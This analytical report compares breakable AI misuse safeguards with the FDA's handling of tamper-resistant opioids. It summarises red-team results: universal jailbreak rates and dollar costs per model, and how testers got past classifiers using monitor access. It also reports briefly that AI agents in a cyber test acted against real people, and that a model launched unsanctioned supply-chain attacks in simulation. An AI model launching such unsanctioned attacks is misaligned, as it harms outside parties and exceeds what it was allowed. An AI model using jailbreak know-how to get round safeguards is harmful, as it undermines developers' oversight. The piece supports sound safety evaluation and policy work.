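# Releasing Capable AI Models When Their Misuse Safeguards Can Be Broken: What the Drug Regulators' Record Shows

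## What do breakable AI safeguards have in common with tamper-resistant pills?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model use to try to keep people from doing serious harm with it, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a dangerous virus. An abuse-deterrent formulation is a version of a drug, usually an opioid painkiller, that is harder or less rewarding to crush, snort or inject. In both cases, the product has large benefits, but a minority of the people who get hold of it will misuse it, and the maker sells it knowing that some of them can defeat its protective feature.

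The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, has dealt with this problem for decades. Opioids relieve severe pain but also produce euphoria and addiction. More than 12 million Americans took prescription opioids nonmedically in 2010, and 16,651 died of overdoses, according to figures collected in *OxyContin, the FDA, and Drug Control* (Reisfield, 2014). Of those 12 million, 54 percent had last got the drug free from a friend or relative. Regulators use the term diversion for the passing of drugs from legitimate patients to other people.

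AI developers faced this problem much later. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), one early customer used the model to complete a change to its software in a day, when the work would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that, without safeguards, people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage.

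Reisfield, a physician, compares tamper-resistant opioids to door locks, which are useful even though some people can pick them. Some patients always take their opioids as prescribed and need no lock. Others are addicted and will pick the lock or find another supply. The lock makes a difference to the large, mixed group in between, which includes the bored, the curious, the patient who shares pills with a cousin, and the grandson who looks in the medicine cabinet. How well this argument applies to AI depends on how much damage the few people determined to break the safeguards can do, since safeguards do least to stop them.

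### The layers of an AI safeguard

Most people use commercial AI models through a website or app that sends their requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can put several checks between the user and the answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of these checks for an imaginary developer.

The user first needs an account, and the developer verifies the user's identity, much as a bank does, so that a person it bans cannot easily return under another name. A classifier then screens each request. This separate AI system, typically much smaller than the main model, blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Requests that pass go to the main model, which has had refusal training, in which the developer trains it to decline requests that might help someone cause large-scale harm. A second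 classifier then checks the request and the answer together, and can still block the answer.

Both classifiers keep a log, which the developer uses for slower measures. The developer suspends an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities. Clymer and colleagues also have the developer pay outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, and use those reports to retrain the model and the classifiers every 24 hours.

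Fable 5 has a similar structure. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's product. When a classifier triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

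Classifiers cannot reliably determine a user's intentions. A request to find the flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from someone who wants to break in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": the company deliberately has its classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and much of the burden fell on honest programmers and biologists.

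Nearly all of these layers work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it without an account, an outside classifier or a log.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only because of their safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them and lets the user use the model as if it had no safeguards.

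Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial to carry out by hand, and that turns any question into a prompt the model answers as its unrestricted version would. Developers fear this kind most because, although an expert may need weeks to find the procedure, the expert can then share it with people who need no skill to use it.

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 launch announcement that "it is likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks." Its goal was to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, the classifiers serve partly to delay attackers. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves hundreds of log entries, which give the developer a chance to ban the account and patch the hole. The classifiers provide little of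 this benefit if the attack works on the first try or nobody is reading the logs.

### How tampering defeats an extended-release opioid

An extended-release opioid is a tablet or capsule that releases its drug slowly, so that a patient in constant pain does not need another dose every few hours. Each tablet or capsule therefore has to hold several hours' supply. OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's brand of the opioid oxycodone, which the FDA approved in December 1995, released its drug over 12 hours.

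The slow release depended on the tablet staying whole. Once someone crushed it, the 12-hour supply came out at once, and the person could swallow the powder, snort it, or dissolve and inject it. Purdue warned in its prescribing information, *Exhibit 1031 OxyContin Label 2001* (2001), that breaking, chewing or crushing a tablet leads to the rapid absorption of "a potentially fatal dose of oxycodone". The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) notes that some people crushed tablets for medical reasons, to sprinkle the drug on food or to give it through a stomach tube. Their crushed tablets also released the full dose at once.

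In April 2010 the FDA approved a reformulated OxyContin, which contains the same drug in a tablet that is harder to crush, break or dissolve. In water, the tablet gradually turns into a thick gel that is difficult to inject. When recreational users with a history of snorting drugs tried both versions finely crushed, they liked the new one less. The FDA's guidance to companies, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), describes other designs, including tablets with an ingredient that irritates the nose and tablets with a sealed-in antagonist, which blocks the opioid's effect and escapes only when someone crushes the tablet.

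The guidance defines abuse-deterrent properties as those that "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". A tougher tablet cannot stop a person from swallowing too many whole, which the FDA called the most common form of opioid abuse. The tablet has to deliver the opioid to the patient, so it will also deliver it to anyone else who swallows it. For the same reason, the boxed warning on the reformulated drug's 2019 label, which the FDA oversees, still directs doctors to tell patients to swallow the tablets whole to avoid a potentially fatal dose.

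AI developers face much the same difficulty. The knowledge that lets a security engineer find and repair a flaw also lets an intruder exploit it, and a developer who removed that knowledge from a model would remove much of what customers pay for. Splitting a harmful project into pieces too ordinary for a classifier to flag is probably the closest equivalent to swallowing the tablets whole, because it gets the user past the safeguards without breaking them.

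A deterrent can also push people toward something worse. The FDA's guidance gives the example of a drug that people both snort and inject. If the manufacturer makes it hard to snort but leaves it easy to inject, some users may switch to injecting it, which carries a greater risk of spreading infectious disease. Such a switch, whether to another method or another product, is called displacement.

### Conditions on sale and access

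Tablet design is only one of the FDA's tools. For a drug with serious safety concerns, the agency can also require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, which the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* defines as a safety program to help ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Some of these programs consist of little more than leaflets and training. The strictest allow only certified prescribers, certified pharmacies or enrolled patients to handle the drug. The FDA's *What's in a REMS?* gives the example of a drug that can cause birth defects, which a pharmacy may dispense to a patient who could be pregnant only after someone verifies a negative pregnancy test. The manufacturer, not the doctor or pharmacist, is responsible for making sure the program meets its requirements, according to the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic*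 (2017).

The type of REMS matters. The REMS that the FDA approved in 2012 for long-acting opioids, including OxyContin, required companies to offer training to prescribers and distribute educational material. It did not enroll patients.

A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA orders a company to run after approval, for instance to assess a known serious risk. The FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* distinguishes it from a postmarketing commitment, which a company agrees to although no law requires it. Every company whose brand-name opioid carries an abuse-deterrent claim must run postmarketing studies that the FDA requires, according to the FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*. The National Academies found that companies often finish required studies late or not at all.

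AI developers have begun to restrict access in a similar way. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. A program that gives vetted users a less restricted model is called trusted access.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about these products tend to treat three questions as one: whether anyone can break the safeguard, whether breaking it causes added harm, and whether the release does more good than harm. Answering "yes" to one of these doesn't answer the other two.

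In the weeks after Fable 5's launch, its safeguards were broken in a way that seems to have given attackers almost nothing new. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting the model that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself while its product was off the market, so it had a strong interest in the result. But the comparison was the right one to run, because what matters is uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give.

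Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might estimate the harm added by releasing a model whose safeguards can be broken. Testers try to extract answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them. The developer then estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much work attackers are willing to put in. It combines these estimates to calculate the risk without the model and the risk with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

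Suppose that an unprotected model would save an attacker 200 hours, but getting answers past the safeguards takes 300. The attacker can break the safeguards but would finish sooner without the model. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that works in minutes, the model would save the attacker nearly 200 hours. The method's weak point is that the developer must rely on expert judgment to make guesses about attackers. The sketch also covers only novices, people with little expertise in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

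A good estimate of added harm doesn't settle whether to release a model. Clymer and colleagues have the developer compare the added risk with a ceiling, and their central claim doesn't count the model's benefits. The FDA has to weigh a drug's benefits as well as its risks, including the drawbacks of the protective feature for honest users. In its guidance, the agency supports keeping some opioids without deterrents available, because patients in hospice care or with difficulty swallowing may need a drug they can take crushed or in solution.

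In April 2013 the FDA had to decide whether companies could sell generic copies of the original, crushable OxyContin. It found that the old tablet had the same therapeutic benefits as the new one but a greater potential for abuse by certain routes, and concluded that its benefits "no longer outweigh its risks". The FDA's judgment changed because a safer way to get the same benefit had appeared; the old tablet itself was the same as in 1995. The second question was still partly open when the FDA decided, because studies of how people were using the new tablets suggested a fall in snorting and injecting but did not yet confirm one.

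## How easily can today's AI safeguards be broken?

By the end of 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every AI system whose safeguards it had tried to break, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Because safeguards have so often been broken, testers now mostly measure how much time, skill or money it takes to break them.

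### Hours of expert work

AISI times how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help misusing biology. The experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model, because an already public attack worked on it. They needed more than 7 hours to break the later model and had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

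This is roughly a 40-fold rise in effort, but it comes from only two models, which AISI does not name and which may have different developers. It also comes from one of the domains that developers defend most heavily. The same safeguards can be much weaker in other domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The time also varied by developer, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

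AISI attributes these gaps mainly to where companies have spent money and effort. A developer may build a classifier that detects only dangerous biology, which leaves requests about other subjects to the model's own refusal training. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to block without annoying honest users. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to help much. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance.

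Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that the testers also improve. A team that has spent two years breaking models knows more tricks than when it started, so a safeguard that takes it seven hours to break in 2026 may be stronger than one that took it seven hours in 2024.

### A model that refused every direct request

The simplest safety test is to ask a model for something harmful and see whether it refuses. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, showed that this test can reveal little. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.

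The researchers then tried three attacks that need no advanced knowledge of machine learning. These succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The slowest attack took about 150 minutes. The fastest took 15 minutes because someone had already posted it on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

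FAR.AI says low-skill people could carry out these attacks, a judgment based on the methods, since its researchers ran the attacks themselves and did not test them with novices. The judgment seems safe for the 15-minute attack, which mostly involves copying. DeepSeek also cannot repair the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

### The price of a jailbreak

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams of testers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that FAR.AI published in July, ran the same attacks against several companies' models and estimated the cost in dollars.

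FAR.AI started with 67 known attack techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers usually combine several techniques into a template that works with any harmful request they insert. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million such templates. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of them at random and had one experienced tester design another 500.

There were 360 harmful requests, or goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half ask for technical details that have little use except to cause harm. Outside experts reviewed the second half for requests that an attacker could make look innocent by leaving out the purpose, because a model that answers such a request may have taken it for an ordinary question.

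Running every template on every goal would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. A template first had to work on at least half of a sample of 8 goals from one domain, and then on at least half of 24 new goals. FAR.AI ran the templates that passed both stages on all 72 goals and counted a template as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of them.

An automated grader decided whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough specific harmful content. FAR.AI's staff checked it against 600 answers they had labeled by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes, so the published counts are probably too low.

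The results that Timm and colleagues report for the four newest models fall into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
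| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's templates worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. They did best in largely the same domains as random templates, so the expert didn't uncover a different kind of weakness.

Biology was again the exception. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's templates produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the detailed results don't support that for biology.

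The $58 is a simple average, the money FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also modeled an attacker who tries templates in random order, screens each on 8 goals, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per template × templates tried before one works

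FAR.AI adjusts the last number for duplication, because an attacker will take longer to find one of ten successful templates if they are all versions of one trick than if they are unrelated. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs from $307 to $581 in the same two domains. The launch statement gives only $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, probably because it uses the simple average. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

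FAR.AI argues that the weaker models' problems are fixable because each involves a known type of attack that other companies already defend against. Under its resulting "Minimal Standard", a model should resist the known attacks that its competitors' models already resist. FAR.AI says models that fail this standard lack up-to-date protection, but it acknowledges that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security. It credits Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which fits AISI's finding that investment matters more than capability.

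### Why "none found" is only a lower bound

FAR.AI showed that universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are rare among the templates it sampled, but not that none exist. If a fraction p of all templates would work, the chance that n random templates all fail is about e^(−pn), which drops below 5 percent once pn exceeds 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 templates in 1,000 work. With more than 100 million possible templates, that could still leave hundreds of thousands of working templates.

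FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into a minimum expected cost of about $14,200. The figure is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology and for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank the models that reached it. A longer failed search would have raised the figure without any model becoming harder to break. The figure is also an average, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

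The limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly probe a model and adjust to its responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Those methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the strongest defenses. FAR.AI also didn't count narrower breaks. F5 (2026), a security company, reports that Anthropic described the bypass Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 in June as narrow and non-universal, so it probably wouldn't have counted.

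Two competent tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, describes several rounds of testing by AISI. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.

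AISI had help that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI then worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, though AISI expects more testing would turn up similar ones. The results suggest that low-effort, familiar attacks fail on GPT-5.6 Sol but that well-informed experts can get past its safeguards. A determined criminal would have less information than AISI but perhaps much more time.

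OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, against 83.6 percent for the normal model, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time. After further changes it never succeeded, but that result doesn't show that the safeguards would stop other attacks.

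Repairs to safeguards also need independent checking, which doesn't always happen. AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have released new models since FAR.AI's July tests, and independent testing has had trouble keeping up. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarizes news reports that in September the White House asked the two companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the administration had reversed the request by October 11.

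AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people outside the test, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets on its own initiative during a simulated exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt, so the results don't measure how well those classifiers stop a human attacker.

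OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult and adversarial requests. FAR.AI objects to this common way of reporting because a comparison with a company's previous model shows improvement but not how the new model compares with competitors or any fixed standard.

### Proposals for a common standard

There is no agreed way to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a report from the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations for biology. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and break the results down by type of biological risk. They would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model remains afterward, and specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model's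 uplift grows and how they will reassess them when new findings emerge. The report also recommends trusted access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight to make up for any restrictions the developer relaxes.

Another recommendation is to give a separate verdict on each major deployment configuration, meaning each form in which a company offers a model. A test of Fable 5, for instance, reveals little about what a customer of the less restricted Mythos 5 could do. OpenAI gives the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 an extra set of classifiers that the Luna version lacks, and it lets vetted users do work that it blocks for everyone else.

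Even one setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models through extended conversations. Its success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast fell by about 45 percentage points when the model's reasoning mode was on, which makes it work through a problem before answering. A business that builds a product on such a model may not know which setting was used to produce a published score.

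GovAI's report also recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests. FAR.AI's 360 goals are all harmful, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that is meant to correct for this by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common attacks.

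These proposals would make scores easier to compare, but they leave a gap that the GovAI report acknowledges, because current evaluations focus on the model and its built-in protections and largely leave out account checks and monitoring after release. The report outlines a preliminary framework for combining all these layers into overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker.

### From a broken safeguard to actual harm

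*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), distinguishes tests of a model, of a configured system, of its safeguards, and of what people can do with its help. Each kind of test supports different conclusions. FAR.AI's benchmark and AISI's timed attacks test safeguards, and neither group claims to have measured harm.

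FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but FAR.AI cites newer work suggesting this effect disappears as models become more capable. AISI warns that its measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The prices also leave out much of what an attacker would face. FAR.AI's estimate covers the cost of querying the model and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. It excludes the attacker's time and the risk of a ban, although FAR.AI's own tests took several hundred thousand prompts. OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow attackers even after one jailbreak succeeds, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help repeatedly.

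FAR.AI argues, however, that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, in which case the weakest available model matters more than the strongest. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't observe any attackers. The FDA's evidence has the same limit when a company tests whether a new tablet can be crushed and dissolved in a laboratory, since the result can't show how many people will try or what they will take instead.

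Studies of how people perform with a model's help come closer to measuring harm. In one, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure compared with those who had only the internet. That difference makes the bypassing of biology safeguards worrying, though a person with a feasible procedure would still have to carry it out in a laboratory.

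## Why did the FDA approve deterrents it knew could be defeated?

The FDA approved the reformulated OxyContin because it expected the new tablet to be somewhat harder to abuse than the one already on sale, and just as good at treating pain. Rappaport, who directed the FDA division that reviewed painkillers, wrote in *Summary Review for Regulatory Action* (2009) that people intent on defeating the slow release could still do so, but he called the new tablet "an important incremental change".

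### How the new OxyContin won approval

Purdue applied in November 2007, and the FDA turned the application down in October 2008. The studies were poor, there was no adequate REMS, and Purdue planned to reformulate only its weaker tablets while still selling the 60 and 80 milligram tablets in the old, crushable form under the same name. The FDA had already warned Purdue that doctors might assume the strongest tablets had the new protection too. Purdue eventually agreed to reformulate every strength.

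The FDA also asked for more realistic tests. It wanted testers who did not know which tablet they were handling, preferably from an independent laboratory. It told Purdue to consult people experienced in extracting oxycodone from OxyContin for abuse.

In September 2009 the FDA put the new results to a committee of outside advisers. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes* (2009), 14 members voted for approval, 4 voted against and 1 abstained. But many members complained that Purdue's data lacked detail, and several doubted that the change would do much to reduce abuse. The majority relied on a potential benefit to "a small subset of patients". The committee called for safety studies after launch and urged the FDA to make sure that Purdue did not exaggerate the improvement.

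Rappaport expected real but limited gains. People could no longer use ordinary household tools to turn the tablet into a powder for snorting or injecting. A casual user who chewed it, or a nurse who crushed it for a feeding tube, would be less likely to release a lethal dose at once. But the FDA's specialists found that the oxycodone was "still relatively easily extracted".

These gains were enough because the benefits had not changed. Purdue showed that the old and new tablets produced equivalent levels of oxycodone in the blood, so the FDA did not ask it to prove again that the drug relieved pain. Of two tablets that treat pain equally well, the one that is a little harder to abuse is better, however dangerous both may be. This holds only if the new ingredients do no harm of their own, and those in Opana ER, another reformulated opioid, did.

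The FDA approved the new tablet on April 5, 2010, and required Purdue to study its effect on abuse. A few months earlier, Rappaport had thought Purdue's three proposed studies looked inadequate, but the FDA needed only a timetable for the studies before approval, not an agreed design. Purdue acknowledged there was "no evidence" that the new version was less subject to abuse or addiction, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA approves harder to abuse OxyContin formulation*. By August 10, 2010, Purdue had stopped shipping the old tablets.

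### Four kinds of study

The FDA approved the new OxyContin before it had published a standard for judging deterrents. It issued final guidance in April 2015 and later reprinted the text in a briefing for advisers considering another opioid (FDA, 2018). Companies generally carry out three kinds of study before approval and a fourth after launch.

First, laboratory staff try to crush, grind and dissolve the drug, using simple tools such as spoons and coffee grinders as well as more sophisticated methods, and compare the results with those for another product. The FDA's stated goal is to manipulate the product until its protection fails, at which point the testers can stop. A company does not fail merely because its testers defeat the protection. The result is a measure of the effort they needed, like the hours AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

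Next, researchers measure how fast the opioid reaches the blood. Volunteers take the drug both intact and after it has been tampered with by the method that released the most opioid in the laboratory. The researchers record the peak concentration and how soon it occurs, because drugs that act faster tend to have more potential for abuse. Healthy volunteers also take naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects.

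In the third kind of study, people who use opioids recreationally take the tampered drug and rate how much they like it.

After launch, the company has to find out whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death have fallen in the population. It compares the deterrent with other opioids, because changes in prescribing rules, policing or the supply of other drugs could also explain a drop. The FDA sets no minimum reduction.

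Only this last kind of study can show whether a deterrent reduces harm, and the evidence has been slow to arrive. Nadel (2018), in *MNK-812 Introduction and Overview*, reported that no maker of a deterrent opioid had yet completed and submitted all its required studies, although the new OxyContin had been on sale for eight years.

### A drug-liking trial, worked through

The volunteers in a drug-liking trial are usually recreational users who are not physically dependent on opioids. They must first show that they can tell the opioid from a placebo. They then take each version of the drug on a different day, in random order and, as far as possible, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither liking nor disliking. The researchers use each person's highest rating.

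Because 50 is neutral, the FDA measures the reduction in liking from there:

reduction = (C − T) ÷ (C − 50) × 100 percent

C is the rating for the ordinary drug and T is the rating for the tampered deterrent. If C is 90 and T is 70, liking has fallen by half.

For the main test, the company chooses a minimum reduction in liking in advance and has to show that the average difference exceeds it. The ordinary drug also has to beat the placebo by at least 15 points, since otherwise the trial could not have detected a deterrent effect. The FDA did not set the minimum reduction, and it acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how large a difference in liking matters and how liking in a trial relates to abuse in the community.

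Purdue's trial of the new OxyContin enrolled 30 recreational users with a history of snorting drugs, of whom 27 finished. They snorted 30 milligrams of oxycodone in several forms, as well as a placebo. The drug's label gives these average peak ratings:

| Drug snorted | Liking | Willingness to take it again |
|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin, finely crushed | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| Original OxyContin, finely crushed | 94.0 | 89.6 |
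| Oxycodone powder | 89.3 | 86.6 |

Applying the formula to these averages gives a 31 percent reduction in liking compared with the original tablet. But the volunteers varied widely. About 43 percent liked the new tablet at least as much as the old one, while about 29 percent had a reduction of at least half. The average rating of 80 is well above neutral, so most of these people still enjoyed the crushed tablet.

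The 2015 guidance recommends a further analysis, which can test whether more than half of the volunteers reach the chosen minimum reduction. OxyContin would have failed that test at a minimum of 30 percent, because only 36 percent of the volunteers had a reduction that large. Stronger deterrents were possible. Targiniq, which combines oxycodone with an antagonist, averaged 59.1 when crushed and snorted, against 94.8 for oxycodone powder. That is a reduction of about 80 percent, though in a separate trial with a higher dose. The FDA approved Targiniq in 2014, but it had not reached the market by the end of 2017.

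A trial's result can depend on the minimum reduction in liking that the company chooses to test for. Nadel's presentation covers a trial of MNK-812, a proposed deterrent tablet, in 38 recreational users. When snorted, it scored 77.4 for liking, against 82.7 for ordinary oxycodone. The difference was statistically significant, but the trial could not establish a reduction of even 10 percent. Yet the users were much less willing to take MNK-812 again (46.4, against 77.0 for oxycodone), possibly because it irritated their noses.

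### What a label can claim

A company with good results before launch may state on the label that its drug has properties "expected to" deter abuse by a particular route, such as snorting, but it must also warn that such abuse is still possible. To claim that the drug has reduced abuse, the company also needs evidence from after launch.

In April 2013 the FDA approved the weaker kind of claim for Purdue's OxyContin. The FDA (2013) agreed that the drug's properties could be expected to make injecting it difficult and to reduce snorting. The label makes no such claim about swallowing, and it warns that people can still abuse the drug by all three routes.

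Companies describe the laboratory attacks only in general terms, to avoid giving readers "a road map" for tampering. The FDA may require a new label if people learn to defeat the protection. It also has companies disclose failures. For example, the label of Apadaz, which the FDA approved in 2018, describes studies that found no deterrent effect on the main measures. But commercial rights can limit disclosure. The first label of Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, omitted favorable data on snorting because a competitor held exclusive rights to that claim.

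The FDA used the term "abuse-deterrent" rather than "tamper-resistant" because the second term already had a regulatory meaning for packaging. It also stressed that "abuse-deterrent" does not mean abuse-proof.

### Safer than what?

Under the guidance, a company can generally show that a drug deters abuse only by comparing it with another product. The first deterrent version of an opioid may only need to deter abuse better than an ordinary version. Once the FDA has approved a deterrent version, it expects companies to compare later products with that version, and a product that is easier to tamper with may not get a deterrent claim. The FDA declined to set an absolute standard because it expected competition to keep improving the technology.

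FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for AI models is also relative, because what it requires depends on competitors' models. A relative standard can rise over time, but it cannot establish that even the best product is safe, and it achieves little if people can easily get an unprotected product instead.

### Removing the crushable original

Crushable tablets could return to the market even after Purdue stopped selling the original OxyContin. Under a 1984 law, a generic manufacturer can usually copy an approved drug without repeating the expensive clinical trials. This applies even to a discontinued drug, unless the FDA finds that the maker withdrew it for safety or effectiveness reasons. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Okays Purdue's Newer OxyContin; Payors And Physicians Chew On Drug's Benefit* warned that generics could arrive in 2013 unless the FDA acted.

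Several parties petitioned the FDA to rule on whether Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons other than safety. Purdue wanted the FDA to find that safety was the reason, which put it in an awkward position. In a 2012 petition, it argued that the original had been safe and effective when patients took it as directed, but that it had withdrawn the drug "for safety reasons", so nobody could use it as the basis for a generic. Purdue stood to gain a great deal if the FDA agreed. The FDA ruled in its favor on April 16, 2013, and approved the new label claim the same day. *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms* (Karst, 2013) points out that an OxyContin patent was due to expire that day. In August the FDA formally withdrew approval of the original, and Purdue waived its right to a hearing (FDA, *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application*, 2013).

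Purdue's commercial interest doesn't make the decision wrong. If several companies had sold crushable copies, people who wanted to snort or inject the drug could have switched to those. Honest patients would probably have switched too, because generics usually cost less, and some of their tablets would have reached friends and relatives. The new tablet would then have protected few of the people it was meant for.

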